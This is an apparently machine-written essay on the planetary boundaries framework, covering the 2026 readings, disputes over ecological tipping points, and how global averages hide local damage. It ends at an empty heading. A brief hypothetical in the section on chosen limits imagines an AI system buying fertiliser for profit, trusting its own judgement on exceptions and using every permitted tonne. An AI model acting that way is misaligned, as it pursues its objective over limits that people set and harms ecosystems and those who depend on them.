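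Carbon dioxide isn't the only thing that warms or cools the planet, so the scientists added a second control variable, radiative forcing. This is the change in the Earth's energy balance at the top of the atmosphere that people have caused since about 1750, measured in watts per square metre. It includes the warming from methane and other greenhouse gases and the cooling from haze. The boundary is +1.0, the high-risk line is +1.5, and the latest reading is +3.1.

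The two variables indicate quite different levels of risk. A standard approximation puts the forcing from carbon dioxide alone at 5.35 × ln(C/280), where C is the concentration in ppm. This gives 1.2 watts per square metre at 350 ppm and 2.5 at 450 ppm. With carbon dioxide alone, the forcing would reach its high-risk line at about 371 ppm, long before the concentration reached its own. The forcing limits are therefore much stricter at the top of the range, and someone who watched only the concentration would think there was still some room before the high-risk zone. PIK uses the worse of the two readings and places climate change as a whole in the high-risk zone.

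### Three versions of biosphere integrity

Choosing what to measure is much harder for the living world. In 2009 the process was called "biodiversity loss", and Rockström and colleagues chose the extinction rate as its control variable, measured in extinctions per million species-years. At a rate of 1, which is about the natural background rate, a world with a million species would lose one a year.

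Rockström and colleagues set the planetary boundary at 10 extinctions per million species per year, with a range of uncertainty up to 100. The limit would allow about 20 extinctions a year among the roughly two million species that biologists have described. They called the figure preliminary and considered the extinction rate a weak indicator. It reacts slowly and doesn't measure what a species did before it disappeared. A fish species could decline by 99% and stop playing any part in its food web without adding to the count.

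In 2015 Steffen and colleagues renamed the process "change in biosphere integrity" and divided it into two parts. The genetic part represents life's long-term capacity to adapt. They would have preferred to measure genetic variation directly but lacked global data, so they kept the extinction rate and its limit of 10, and added an aspirational goal of about 1.

The functional part covers what organisms do in the Earth system. It is measured with the Biodiversity Intactness Index, which compares the current abundance of many kinds of organism with their pre-industrial abundance. The planetary boundary was set at 90%, with an uncertainty range extending down to 30%. The range was this wide because nobody knew how the index related to the state of the Earth. Scientists had calculated the index only for southern Africa, where it stood at 84%.

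In 2023, Richardson and colleagues replaced the index with human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP). Net primary production is the plant growth left after plants meet their own energy needs, and it feeds nearly everything else alive. HANPP is the amount people harvest plus the growth lost because fields, pastures or roads have replaced wilder vegetation. The planetary boundary is 10% of preindustrial net primary production, and the high-risk line is 20%.

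This measure is useful because researchers can calculate it for the whole world and for past centuries, and because it describes a flow of energy on which ecosystems depend. In the Holocene before industrialization, the century-long average of plant growth varied by only about 2%, so diverting 10% is a large change compared with natural variation. But 10% is a provisional choice. Richardson and colleagues estimate that people crossed this limit in the late nineteenth century, when carbon dioxide was only slightly above its preindustrial level. If they are right, either the damage takes a long time to appear or the limit is very cautious.

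HANPP also leaves out much of what people mean by a healthy ecosystem. A diverse forest and an unharvested tree plantation could both leave plenty of growth for other organisms, but the plantation would support far fewer species. The extinction rate is supposed to reflect that difference, but it does so only after species have died out.

### The nine planetary boundaries in 2026

*Planetary Health Check 2026* (Caesar, Rockström et al., 2026) finds that people have crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries. According to PIK's press release, carried by Muser Press as *2026 report finds seven planetary boundaries beyond safe limits* (2026), all seven are at their highest recorded levels of transgression. The readings below come from Globaïa's *A Living Field Guide* (2026), an interactive companion to the report.

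| Process | Control variable | Planetary boundary | High-risk line | 2026 reading | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide in the air | 350 ppm | 450 ppm | 426 ppm | Increasing risk |
| | Human-caused radiative forcing | +1.0 W/m² | +1.5 W/m² | +3.1 W/m² | High risk |
| Biosphere integrity | Extinctions per million species-years | 10 | 100 | about 100 | High risk |
| | HANPP, as a share of preindustrial plant growth | 10% | 20% | 21% | High risk |
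| Land-system change | Forest left, as a share of original cover | 78% | 54% | 64% | Increasing risk |
| Freshwater change | Land with disturbed river flow | 12.9% | 50% | 22.6% | Increasing risk |
| | Land with disturbed soil moisture | 12.4% | 50% | 22.0% | Increasing risk |
| Biogeochemical flows | Nitrogen fixed for farming, per year | 62 million tonnes | 82 million tonnes | 165 million tonnes | High risk |
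| | Mined phosphorus spread on cropland, per year | 6.2 million tonnes | 11.2 million tonnes | 18.2 million tonnes | High risk |
| Novel entities | Synthetic chemicals released without adequate safety tests | 0% | none | above 0% | High risk |
| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation of surface water | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.85 | Increasing risk |
| Aerosol loading | Difference in haze between the hemispheres | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 | Safe |
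| Ozone depletion | Ozone in the stratosphere, in Dobson units | 277 | 263 | 285.7 | Safe |

Corals and many shellfish build their skeletons and shells from the mineral aragonite, and lower aragonite saturation makes this harder. Novel entities are substances such as plastics, pesticides and other synthetic chemicals. Their limit of zero is a rule about testing rather than an estimate of how much pollution the Earth can withstand. PIK puts them in the high-risk zone even though they have no high-risk line.

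Both processes in the safe zone, ozone depletion and aerosol loading, have improved over the last decade. Ozone has been recovering since countries banned the chemicals that destroyed it, though Sangomla reports that the recovery has slowed. The aerosol figure does not reflect conditions over South Asia, where haze measures 0.32, above a proposed regional limit of 0.25, and is weakening the monsoon.

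Differences between yearly editions don't reliably show how the planet changed. The readings for nitrogen, phosphorus, river flow, soil moisture and ozone are the same as in the 2025 edition, and PIK notes that some of the data predate 2026. Readings can also change because the science was revised, as Globaïa warns on its dashboard. Forest cover went from 59% to 64%, while its planetary boundary went from 75% to 78%. HANPP fell from 30% to 21%. Forest cover and HANPP can't have changed that much in a year, so if all seven transgressions are at record levels, PIK must have recalculated these two series.

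Revising the estimate of preindustrial conditions can change whether a planetary boundary counts as crossed, as it did for ocean acidification. That boundary is a minimum of 80% of the preindustrial saturation. Older publications put the preindustrial value at 3.44, which made the limit 2.75. The Health Check now uses 3.57, which raises the limit to 2.86. The latest reading, 2.85, is just below the new limit but above the old one. The 2025 announcement that people had crossed a seventh planetary boundary therefore depended on the better estimate as well as on acidification itself. Carbon dioxide continues to acidify the sea, so saturation would probably have fallen below the old limit before long too.

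Other processes were also added to the list of transgressed boundaries when scientists changed how they measured them or measured them for the first time. In 2009 Rockström and colleagues counted three transgressions: climate change, biodiversity loss and nitrogen. Their limit for land was that crops should cover no more than 15% of the ice-free surface, and the world was within it. In 2015 Steffen and colleagues measured forest cover instead, and land-system change exceeded the new limit. The original limit for fresh water was 4,000 cubic kilometres consumed a year, when people used about 2,600. Fresh water also exceeded its limit once scientists switched to measuring disturbance to rivers and soils. They had no measure for novel entities until 2022.

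So each of the four transgressions added since 2009 coincided with a new definition, a new baseline or a first attempt at measurement. This makes the rise from three to seven transgressed boundaries a poor guide to how fast the Earth has deteriorated, although the new measures may well be better and the pressures behind them have mostly grown. The individual measurements are more useful, especially those whose definition has stayed the same, such as carbon dioxide concentration, which rose from 387 to 426 ppm.

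### Limits with and without a proposed threshold

Rockström and colleagues divided the processes into two groups in 2009. For climate change, ocean acidification and ozone depletion, they thought a threshold might exist for the whole planet. The others were mostly slow processes without a known global threshold, such as land clearing, freshwater use and species loss.

Even in the first group, the link between the threshold and the limit varies. For climate change it is fairly direct, since the limit marks the lower end of the range in which the ice sheets may become unstable. It is less direct for the ocean, where aragonite starts to dissolve when its saturation falls below 1. The global average is well above 1, but cold polar water will fall below it much sooner. The limit on the average is meant to keep polar water above 1 and conditions tolerable for most coral reefs.

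Ozone has a well-documented threshold only over Antarctica, where chlorine from industrial chemicals combined with very cold clouds to open a hole that nobody had predicted. The planetary boundary covers ozone outside the polar regions, where Rockström and colleagues saw no clear threshold. They set the boundary at a 5% loss. The Health Check uses a reference value of 292 Dobson units, which puts the boundary at 277, as shown in the table, and the high-risk line, a 10% loss, at 263.

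Phosphorus falls between the groups. In the distant past, large parts of the ocean lost their oxygen, and a big enough flow of phosphorus from the land might cause this again. Rockström and colleagues therefore proposed a limit of about 11 million tonnes a year on the amount reaching the sea, though they were very unsure where the threshold lay. In 2015 Steffen and colleagues added a stricter limit, shown in the table, of 6.2 million tonnes a year on phosphorus in fertiliser. It is meant to prevent widespread damage to lakes and rivers like that in Lake Erie. Many shallow lakes have thresholds, but at different phosphorus loads, so the global total need not have one.

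The limits for the remaining processes are based on different kinds of reasoning. Rockström and colleagues set their first nitrogen limit at 35 million tonnes a year, a quarter of what people were fixing at the time, and described it as a guess. Later work on water pollution raised it to 62 million tonnes. The 75% limit for forests in the 2025 edition combined regional limits of 85% for tropical and boreal forests, which influence the climate most, and 50% for temperate forests.

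Steffen and colleagues defended setting limits on processes that have no global threshold, arguing that these processes affect the Earth's resilience, meaning its capacity to absorb shocks. A planet with fewer forests takes up less carbon dioxide, so a given amount of emissions warms it more. This is a good reason to limit the clearing of forests, but it doesn't determine whether to stop at 75% or 78%.

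The consequences of crossing a limit also differ between the groups. If a threshold for the ice sheets lies somewhere above 350 ppm, each extra part per million carries some chance of starting a collapse that would be irreversible for thousands of years. The 63rd million tonnes of nitrogen probably does about as much harm as the 62nd, and most of that harm is local. Scientists disagree about how many of the proposed global thresholds exist.

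## Whether there are real thresholds behind the boundaries

People who argue about planetary boundaries often confuse three claims, each broader than the last. The first is that a single ecosystem, such as a shallow lake, can tip, meaning that it passes a threshold, its own feedbacks move it to another state, and it does not readily return. The second is that parts of the Earth system, such as an ice sheet, can tip. The third is that the biosphere as a whole has a tipping point. The evidence is good for lakes, fairly good for some parts of the Earth system and thin for the biosphere. The thin evidence for the third claim matters most for limits on worldwide totals, such as extinctions, because these limits can mark real thresholds only if that claim is true.

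### Single ecosystems

Shallow lakes are the textbook case of local tipping, but grassland can also turn to forest, and kelp beds to barrens full of sea urchins (Hughes, Carpenter and colleagues, 2013, *Multiscale regime shifts and planetary boundaries*). Such changes are hard to predict and often costly or impossible to reverse.

Brook, Ellis and colleagues (2013) are sceptical about global tipping, but they report in *Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?* that where a species has a threshold for habitat loss, it tends to lie at 10–30% of the original cover remaining. Above that level, numbers fall roughly in step with habitat. Below it, numbers fall faster than the habitat does, because the remaining patches are too small to sustain a population and too far apart for animals to move between them.

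Ecologists disagree about how common these thresholds are and whether anyone can find them in time to use them. Ian Donohue, an ecologist at Trinity College Dublin, says in the university's *Ecosystem tipping points unhelpful for developing environmental policies* that a threshold is useful only if people can pinpoint it in existing data or, better still, predict it.

A team that included Donohue and was led by Helmut Hillebrand of the University of Oldenburg applied this standard in 2020. The team sorted 24 published meta-analyses, each of which pools the results of many earlier studies, into 36 datasets by type of pressure and response. The datasets contained 4,601 comparisons between a disturbed site and an undisturbed one. The pressures included fertiliser, warming, fishing, changes in land use and the loss of species. The responses were measures of how an ecosystem works, such as the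 mass of its plants. The team left out laboratory experiments and studies of single species.

If ecosystems have thresholds, more of them should cross those thresholds as pressure rises. Their responses should then vary more, because some have crossed and others haven't, and might form two separate clusters. The response changed with pressure in 23 of the 36 datasets. The spread of responses changed significantly in eight, but the change looked like the effect of a threshold in only three of those, which covered mammals under changing land use, corals under warming, and the respiration of microbes given fertiliser. None of the 36 datasets showed two clusters.

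That last result is weaker than it sounds. The team also ran their tests on artificial data with planted thresholds. The test for clusters detected these in clean data but lost its power at moderate noise, and field data are noisy. Pooling can also hide thresholds, because a lake that tips at one phosphorus load and a lake that tips at twice that load blur together on the same graph. Few of the experiments lasted longer than a few tens of generations of the organisms in them, so they could also have missed slow shifts.

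Four other researchers, three of them at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, published objections in 2021. They argued that the well-studied cases of tipping remain valid whatever a pooled analysis finds, and that people can define a safe operating space by how much change they find acceptable, whether or not there is a threshold. Hillebrand's team agreed that thresholds exist, but replied that a list of positive cases can't show how common they are, because studies that look for a threshold and find none are hard to publish. Their own analysis used data collected for other purposes, so it should suffer less from this bias.

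Both sides seem to be right. The synthesis doesn't settle how many ecosystems tip, but it is good evidence that pooled data will rarely show where the tipping points are. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* attributes much of the dispute to people studying different things at different scales with different methods, so that single studies report thresholds more often than syntheses do.

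Some ecosystem measures changed more than fivefold even under the weakest disturbances. So a single worldwide limit that protected every ecosystem might have to be close to zero.

### Parts of the Earth system

The newest evidence on this scale comes from coral reefs. In *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, a companion to the University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025) estimate that warm-water reefs tip at 1 to 1.5°C of global warming, with a central estimate of 1.2°C. Warming is now about 1.35°C, and the single year 2024 was above 1.5°C. The National Oceanography Centre's (2025) summary of the report describes unprecedented coral deaths under repeated mass bleaching. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025), the reefs' tipping point is the first the Earth system has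 reached, and extensive reefs will be lost unless warming is reversed. According to the report, melting ice sheets, the death of the Amazon rainforest and the collapse of major ocean currents are expected to follow if governments do not act.

Hughes and colleagues point to further evidence in records of abrupt climate changes in the distant past. Before these changes, the climate fluctuated more slowly, as one would expect of a system losing its ability to recover from small disturbances.

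The reef estimate supports the planetary boundary for carbon dioxide. If doubling the gas brings 3°C of warming, and everything else that warms or cools the planet is ignored, then 1°C of eventual warming corresponds to about 353 parts per million and 1.5°C to about 396. Rockström and colleagues set their limit of 350 largely with ice sheets in mind, but it also lies just below this range for reefs.

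The world's reefs may be one system that tips, or thousands of systems that tip at about the same temperature. The distinction makes little difference for the reefs, but it is central to the dispute about the biosphere.

### The biosphere as a whole

In 2012 Anthony Barnosky and colleagues proposed that human activity could push all life on Earth past a tipping point. Brook and colleagues responded with a testable definition. They said a planetary tipping point exists if the worldwide total of some ecosystem feature, such as stored carbon, responds to rising pressure with a sharp bend or jump.

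Local tipping points don't by themselves create a global one. Suppose that 900 forests each tip at a different level of pressure, spread evenly between 10 and 100 units. Every forest has a sharp threshold, but each extra unit of pressure in that range tips ten more, so the total number of untipped forests falls in a straight line.

A jump happens only if the thresholds lie close together or one forest's tipping causes others to tip. If each forest that tips adds 0.05 units to the pressure on all the others, perhaps by releasing carbon, each extra unit of outside pressure tips about twenty forests instead of ten. The decline is faster but still steady. If each adds 0.1 units, that is just enough to tip the next forest, so once the first forest tips, all the rest follow.

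Brook and colleagues looked for ecosystems that respond alike, strong links between continents, and a pressure that is much the same everywhere. They concluded that none of the four pressures they examined on land met these conditions.

- **Climate change.** Temperature and rainfall change by different amounts in different regions, and ecosystems vary in how they respond. Shifting vegetation does release carbon dioxide, which could link the continents, but far less of it and far more slowly than fossil fuels and deforestation do.
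- **Land use.** People were using more land than ever before, yet over the previous half-century the total growth of the world's plants had stayed fairly stable, and the land had gone on absorbing carbon at the same rate or faster.
- **Broken-up habitat.** The thresholds differ from species to species, and the fields that isolate one species are home to another.
- **Loss of species.** The world total is falling, but the workings of an ecosystem depend on the species living in it. On about two-thirds of the land, Ellis had estimated, newly introduced species outnumber those that have disappeared locally.

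They concluded that the global number of species is a poor guide to how well the biosphere works, not that extinctions are harmless. They also acknowledged some long-distance links. For example, farms in the western United States have fed so many migrating snow geese that the birds have wrecked Arctic ecosystems.

The argument is persuasive for forests and grasslands but less so for reefs. Warming reaches all reefs, and they seem to tip within half a degree of one another. Brook and colleagues, whose conclusion is about life on land, themselves name a worldwide collapse of reefs about 200 million years ago as a possible global tipping point.

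Hughes and colleagues, who included Rockström and Scheffer, replied that sceptics confuse the speed of a change with its shape. Vegetation took thousands of years to adjust after the last ice age, so an ecosystem that has passed a tipping point may seem to decline smoothly for centuries. This is a good reason not to expect a sudden worldwide collapse, but many local tipping points can still add up to a smooth global decline. In the example of the 900 forests, the total falls in a straight line even if one waits until every forest has settled.

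Their appeal to the fossil record is a better reply. The spread of flowering plants and the mass extinction that ended the dinosaurs were both global, although the world was then, as now, varied and only weakly connected. But Lenton and Williams (2013), in *On the Origin of Planetary-Scale Tipping Points*, trace past global tipping, which they consider rare, to the coupled dynamics of the whole planet rather than to its weakly linked local ecosystems. They add that evolutionary innovations have also transformed the world. So the biosphere might tip because the climate or the oceans did, which would be a reason to limit carbon dioxide but not to expect a threshold in the number of extinctions.

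Hughes and colleagues also argue that trade and travel are tying distant ecosystems together. The Mediterranean has almost 1,000 introduced species and has recently gained about 25 more each year. In the forest example, people are raising the 0.05, though nobody knows how far it is from 0.1. Hughes and colleagues say it is uncertain whether human activity will set off a global shift. Ellis, on the other side of the debate, wrote in Anthroecology Lab's *Global Change* that he hoped science would one day have the evidence to settle such questions. That may take a long time, because if a global shift can take millennia and look smooth throughout, today's measurements can hardly confirm it or rule it out.

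### The exchange of 2017–2018

In late 2017, *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*, by Montoya, Donohue and Pimm, renewed the dispute by attacking the limit of 10 extinctions per million species-years. They pointed out that a species becomes extinct when its last member dies, so the extinction rate is a series of momentary spikes and means nothing until someone chooses a period over which to average it. Averaged over a decade, the global rate would have been exceptional when Polynesians settled Hawaii, which the paper dates to about 1,500 years ago, because the settlers wiped out so many island species. No ecosystem on the far side of the world collapsed as a result. Montoya and colleagues also saw no reason why the speed of loss should matter rather than its size.

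They also saw a moral hazard, because talk of a "safe" space encourages people to believe that growth within limits does no harm. People may conclude that they can go on depleting the planet as long as it isn't visibly collapsing. As an example of the damage this thinking can do, they cited advice to European foresters on avoiding a tipping point in timber production. It recommended thinning woods and planting hardier trees, which endangers old trees and the many species that depend on them.

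The complaint about averaging is correct, but fixing the period at a century would answer it. The Hawaiian case is a more serious objection because it is strong evidence against the idea that a burst of extinctions causes a global collapse, though not against a limit on long-run losses. Montoya and colleagues also wrote that the framework's supporters think global processes "very generally" have tipping points, but the 2009 paper had listed species loss among the processes with no known global threshold.

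Rockström, Richardson and Steffen criticised this mistake in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* of 20 November 2017. They quoted their own earlier statement that a planetary boundary "is not equivalent to a global threshold or tipping point". They had assumed no such point for most of the processes, including biodiversity. Even where the evidence suggests a threshold, they had not placed the boundary at it.

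Rockström and his co-authors found the charge of moral hazard bizarre. Extinctions were running at 10 to 100 times the limit, so meeting it would require enormous changes in how people use land and sea. They argued that nobody would abandon those changes on reaching the target. Countries had brought the ozone layer back within its limit and kept it there. They also asked why people would relax after meeting a planetary boundary but not after meeting the United Nations targets of protecting 17% of the land and 10% of the ocean, which Montoya and colleagues had praised.

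They were right about the definition. Their comparison with the United Nations targets is also good, because any numerical target can lead people to stop when they reach it. But ozone is an easier case than extinction. Countries protected the ozone layer by phasing out the chemicals that destroyed it, whereas the extinction limit permits a steady loss. At 10 extinctions per million species-years, which is within the limit, the world would lose about 1% of its species every thousand years.

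The scientists who developed the framework have not always distinguished limits from tipping points. Steffen and colleagues' reason for making biosphere integrity a core boundary doesn't strictly require a tipping point, but many readers would take it to mean one. In McKinsey's interview *Pulling back from the boundaries*, Rockström said that crossing a boundary is risky because it "would trigger tipping points". Other ecologists have understood the framework the same way. *Thresholds of biodiversity and ecosystem function in a forest ecosystem undergoing dieback*, a study of a declining forest, describes planetary boundaries as a concept that depends on ecological thresholds.

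A shorter reply, written with the biodiversity scientist Georgina Mace, appeared in the journal that had published the attack. By then the framework's developers had compared a tipping point to a cliff and a planetary boundary to a fence near it. In February 2018, Montoya, Donohue and Pimm called this comparison entertaining but unhelpful in *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary*. They also criticized "biosphere integrity", which had replaced the extinction rate, because they found its meaning obscure and could not find its units. They doubted that a limit on it could be planetary, arguing that such measures can really be established only locally.

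A fence near a cliff is a poor image for the biodiversity boundary, because it is hard to say what the fence stands near if nobody claims that there is a cliff. The boundary still has a meaning as a cap on a rising risk, like a fence on a slope that gets steeper. But it loses the drama of the cliff, which probably accounts for much of the idea's public appeal.

The complaint about units was overstated. In *A doubly frustrating exchange*, Rockström, Richardson and Steffen (2018) referred their critics to a table in the 2015 paper that lists a control variable and a value for each limit. The table does give units, but its two measures of biosphere integrity were stopgaps, so Montoya and colleagues had reason to doubt they were ready for use.

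### Discovered limits and chosen limits

A threshold constraint can work as a rule even if there is no real threshold behind it, but whether there is one affects the reasons for obeying it.

Suppose ecologists know that a shallow lake turns murky when its phosphorus load reaches ten tonnes a year. The ninth tonne does little harm, but the tenth leaves the water murky for decades. A limit just under ten tonnes is based on a fact about the lake, so a farmer and an angler who disagree about everything else could agree on where it lies. There is also good reason to treat the limit as absolute, because hardly any benefit from one more tonne would justify the damage to the lake.

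Most planetary boundaries, including those for nitrogen and extinctions, are probably more like speed limits than real thresholds. The faster a car is going, the more likely it is to kill a pedestrian, but the risk doesn't jump between 50 and 51 kilometres an hour. The limit is a round number that someone picked after weighing deaths against journey times.

In an essay explaining the framework they helped develop, Steffen, Robert Costanza and others call the position of a boundary "a normative judgment, informed by science". Robinson and Maggs, responding to an essay by Rockström, would rather not treat planetary boundaries as inviolable, and they worry about researchers' value judgements passing for scientific fact.

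A real threshold that nobody can locate is an intermediate case. Suppose the threshold for the great ice sheets is equally likely to lie anywhere from 350 to 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Each extra part per million then adds one percentage point to the chance of crossing it. Setting the limit at 350 means accepting almost no risk, and setting it at 360 means accepting a 10% risk. People still have to choose how much risk to accept, even though the threshold is real. The main difference from choosing a nitrogen limit is that a mistake would be irreversible, which is a strong argument for a low limit.

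Hughes and colleagues defend setting limits early on similar grounds. They draw three curves for how a system might respond to growing pressure: a smooth slope, a step, and a fold that makes return difficult. A limit at a moderate level of pressure is prudent under all three. This is a sound argument for having a limit, but it doesn't show exactly where to set it.

Without a sharp threshold, a boundary's exact value is arbitrary within a range, and there is less reason to treat the boundary as absolute. If a million tonnes of nitrogen above the limit would prevent a famine, nothing about rivers or soils explains why an agent should refuse to use the extra nitrogen.

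A firm limit can be useful even where the ecosystem has no real threshold. A number is easy to check, and it prevents bargaining in which every farm along the Maumee asks for and gets a small exception. A limit also takes the decision away from those who are badly placed to make it. Most drivers who think they can safely do 70 in a village are wrong, and a speed limit avoids relying on their judgement. Similarly, if an AI system bought fertiliser to raise farmers' profits, its estimate of when an exception is worthwhile would deserve little trust, because its objective gives no weight to Lake Erie.

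A rule with that justification can have exceptions, as speed limits do for ambulances, so long as someone other than the agent grants them. It should also be open to revision. New measurements can correct a limit whether it was discovered or chosen, but people may also revise a chosen limit because they have changed their minds about how much risk to accept. It therefore matters a great deal who has the authority to move a chosen limit, and whether the agents bound by it can influence that decision.

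The word "safe" is harder to defend. Below a sharp threshold, extra pressure may do very little harm, but where harm rises gradually, any extra pressure adds to it. Hillebrand's team warned that environmental limits tend to turn into targets. Officials often set fishing quotas at or above the upper end of what scientists recommend, and farmers use pesticides at the highest permitted dose even where half as much would protect the crop equally well. An agent that pursues profit under a phosphorus limit would likewise use every tonne it was allowed.

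Brook and colleagues feared that belief in a tipping point would make people complacent before they crossed it and fatalistic afterward. Fatalism is the more pressing danger where people have already crossed the limit. If an agent treats the nitrogen limit of 62 million tonnes a year only as a line between permitted and forbidden amounts, it has no reason to prefer 100 million tonnes to today's 165 million, even though the rivers would be much cleaner.

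## What separate global totals leave out

A limit can be useful without a real threshold behind it, but it can't restrict damage that the measured total doesn't reflect. A global total for carbon dioxide leaves out very little, because winds mix the gas around the planet within a year or two, and a tonne from Ohio warms the planet as much as a tonne from Kenya. Forests, rivers and species don't mix this way, so a worldwide figure for them omits where the damage is and which species or forests suffered it. Even good figures for all nine boundaries, read separately, omit how one pressure changes the effect of another.

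### Two worlds with the same average

The Biodiversity Intactness Index, on which Steffen and colleagues set a limit of 90% in 2015, is an average of averages. Clements, Biggs and colleagues (2025), in *A place-based assessment of biodiversity intactness in sub-Saharan Africa*, give the formula. Each species that belongs in a patch of land gets a score, usually between 0 if it has gone and 1 if it is as abundant as it was before modern industrial society. The patch's index is the mean score:

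BII = (1/R) Σₛ Iₛ

Here R is the number of species and Iₛ is the score of species s. The index for a country or the world is the mean over all its patches.

A global average can hide the loss of a whole ecosystem. Suppose two worlds each have ten ecosystems of equal size. In the first, every ecosystem is 90% intact. In the second, nine are untouched and the tenth is completely paved over. Both average 90%, which is exactly at the limit, but the first has thinner populations everywhere and has probably lost no species, while the second has lost every species that lived only in the tenth ecosystem. The world that has lost more species can even have the higher average. A world with all ten ecosystems at 89% would break the limit, while one with nine untouched ecosystems and one at 5% would average 90.5% and stay within it.

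Real averages hide differences nearly as large. Clements and colleagues put sub-Saharan Africa at 76%, but its ecoregions range from 37% in the lowland shrublands of South Africa's Cape to 92% around the Etosha salt pan in Namibia.

A global total for rivers has the same problem. *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* (Rockström, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people alter the monthly flow of any river by no more than 20%. Worldwide, that allows 7,630 cubic kilometres of alteration a year. People alter 3,553, less than half the allowance, but spare water in the Congo doesn't help fish in the Colorado, and only 66% of the world's land meets the limit.

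### Mapping the damage

The obvious remedy is to apply the limit to each place and measure how much land is beyond it. Newbold, Hudson and colleagues (2016) did this for the intactness index. According to Dunning's *Biodiversity falls below 'safe levels' globally*, they analysed 2.38 million records of 39,123 species at 18,659 sites, and used the results to estimate the change in every square kilometre of land. They found that 58.1% of the land, home to 71.4% of the world's people, was beyond the limit. Because the limit was so uncertain, this figure is a more reliable measure of how much the land has changed than of how dangerous the change is.

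Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues (2025), in *Breaching planetary boundaries*, mapped HANPP, the measure that later replaced the index. They used a computer model of the world's vegetation that simulates daily flows of water, carbon and nitrogen. The model covers every year since 1600 and divides the land into cells half a degree of latitude and longitude across, about seven of which would cover the Maumee's watershed. For each cell, they calculated the share of plant growth that people take or prevent, and a second measure, EcoRisk, of how far the vegetation and its flows of water, carbon and nitrogen have changed.

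Stenzel, Priesner and colleagues also needed local limits. To set them, they compared their maps in *Mapping functional biosphere integrity via human appropriated NPP and ecosystem change* (2026) with ten existing indicators of ecosystem health, including the intactness index, to see where damage had already occurred. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Biointegrity data viewer* lists the resulting limit for HANPP as 5% of Holocene plant growth, with high risk starting at 23%.

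By these standards, 60% of the world's land is outside its local safe zone and 38% is at high risk. The figures for 1900 were 37% and 14%, according to PIK's *60 percent of the world's land area is in a precarious state* (2025). Most of the damaged land is in Europe, Asia and North America, where farming has replaced much of the original vegetation.

The local limit can disagree with the global one in either direction. If people took 6% of plant growth everywhere, the world would meet its global limit of 10%, but all of its land would fail the local one. If they took all plant growth from 5% of the land and none from the rest, the world would again meet the global limit. Only that 5% would fail the local limit, but it would be bare.

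Counting land also misses how severe the damage is, because a cell slightly over the limit counts as much as a ruined one. Reporting the high-risk share separately helps. But nobody knows what share of the land can fail before the whole planet is in trouble, and Stenzel and colleagues leave that threshold for further research.

Maps also require better data than totals do, because errors in different places can cancel out in an average. An existing global model of the intactness index gave sub-Saharan Africa 84%, only eight points above the estimate by Clements and colleagues. But it gave Nigeria and Rwanda more than 90%, among the highest scores in the region. Clements and colleagues, who drew on 200 experts on African plants and animals, put Nigeria at 53% and Rwanda at 48%, the two lowest scores. A planner who relied on the global model would have sent help to the wrong countries, even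 though the regional average was roughly right.

### Which species, and which forest

On a map of intactness, gains in one species can still offset the loss of another. Species that thrive among people can score up to 2 on the index. If five of a patch's ten species disappear and the other five double in number, the patch scores 100%.

The index also gives every species equal weight. Of the roughly 50,000 species in the African assessment, about 45,000 are plants and only 102 are large mammals. Large plant-eating mammals have fallen to between 20% and 52% of their former abundance, depending on the group, but the decline barely affects the regional average. Losing elephants and antelopes changes a savanna greatly, even if nearly all its plants survive.

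The old global limit for forest cover had a similar weakness, because new forest in France could make up for cleared rainforest in Brazil. The 75% limit was a weighted average of 85% for tropical and boreal forests and 50% for temperate ones, with temperate forests given about 29% of the weight. If temperate forests grew back completely, tropical and boreal forests could shrink to 65% of their original area without breaching the global limit.

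Pimm, Davies and Gittleman (2026), in *Out of Africa comes no support for global biodiversity catastrophes*, argue that global indices mislead people and will harm conservation on the ground. They criticise all versions of the biodiversity boundaries, as well as the Living Planet Index, which the conservation organisation WWF uses to report an average decline of 73% in monitored animal populations over 50 years. Pimm was also one of the critics in the 2018 dispute over the extinction rate.

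Our World in Data's *Living Planet Index* (2022) explains that that figure doesn't measure how many animals have been lost or what share of populations is shrinking. Suppose one population falls from 100 animals to 10 while another grows from 1,000 to 1,100. The simple average of the two changes is a 40% decline, even though the total number of animals has risen by ten.

Pimm and colleagues tested the claim of catastrophe in sub-Saharan Africa, where the human population has grown three and a half times in 50 years. They reasoned that if crossing a planetary boundary had caused wildlife to collapse, the collapse should be most evident there. They examined 1,623 series of animal counts from the index's database. In 65% of these, people had counted the animals only two to four times, and the shortest series sometimes jumped tenfold between adjacent years, probably because of miscounting. In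 series with at least seven counts, populations were on average growing or close to stable. A 73% decline would require them to shrink by about 3% a year. Of the 14 mammals with the best data, only the black rhino, which poachers kill for its horn, was mostly in decline.

This is good evidence against a recent collapse of Africa's large mammals. It is weaker evidence against the planetary boundaries, because neither the extinction rate nor HANPP measures animal populations, and Rockström and his co-authors had already denied that the biodiversity boundary marks a tipping point. The results are also compatible with the low scores Clements and colleagues gave large mammals, because those scores compare today's numbers with those before colonial settlement. A population could have lost four-fifths of its animals before anyone began counting and held steady since. The animals that people count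 year after year may also be better protected than most. Pimm and colleagues acknowledge that many of the species now occupy a fraction of their former range.

Their claim about harm to conservation is based on argument rather than measurement. They worry that sceptics will use recovering populations to discredit the whole field, and that alarm about the planet will draw attention away from places where conservation works. Both concerns seem plausible. In the Rewilding Institute's *Tales of Earthly Doom and Catastrophe?* (2026), Pimm recommends tracking each species' conservation status, the size of its populations, and the loss and recovery of habitat. Unlike an average, these records would show that the rhino is the species in trouble.

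In a comment on that essay, the coral scientist Douglas Fenner agreed that scientists shouldn't exaggerate. He thinks people have overstated the death of the world's reefs, since most in the Indian and Pacific Oceans have so far recovered from mass coral deaths within about ten years. But he objected that Pimm had left out the effects of warming. Closing a reef to fishing doesn't cool the water, so even perfect records of every coral species would not replace a limit on carbon dioxide.

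### How one limit moves another

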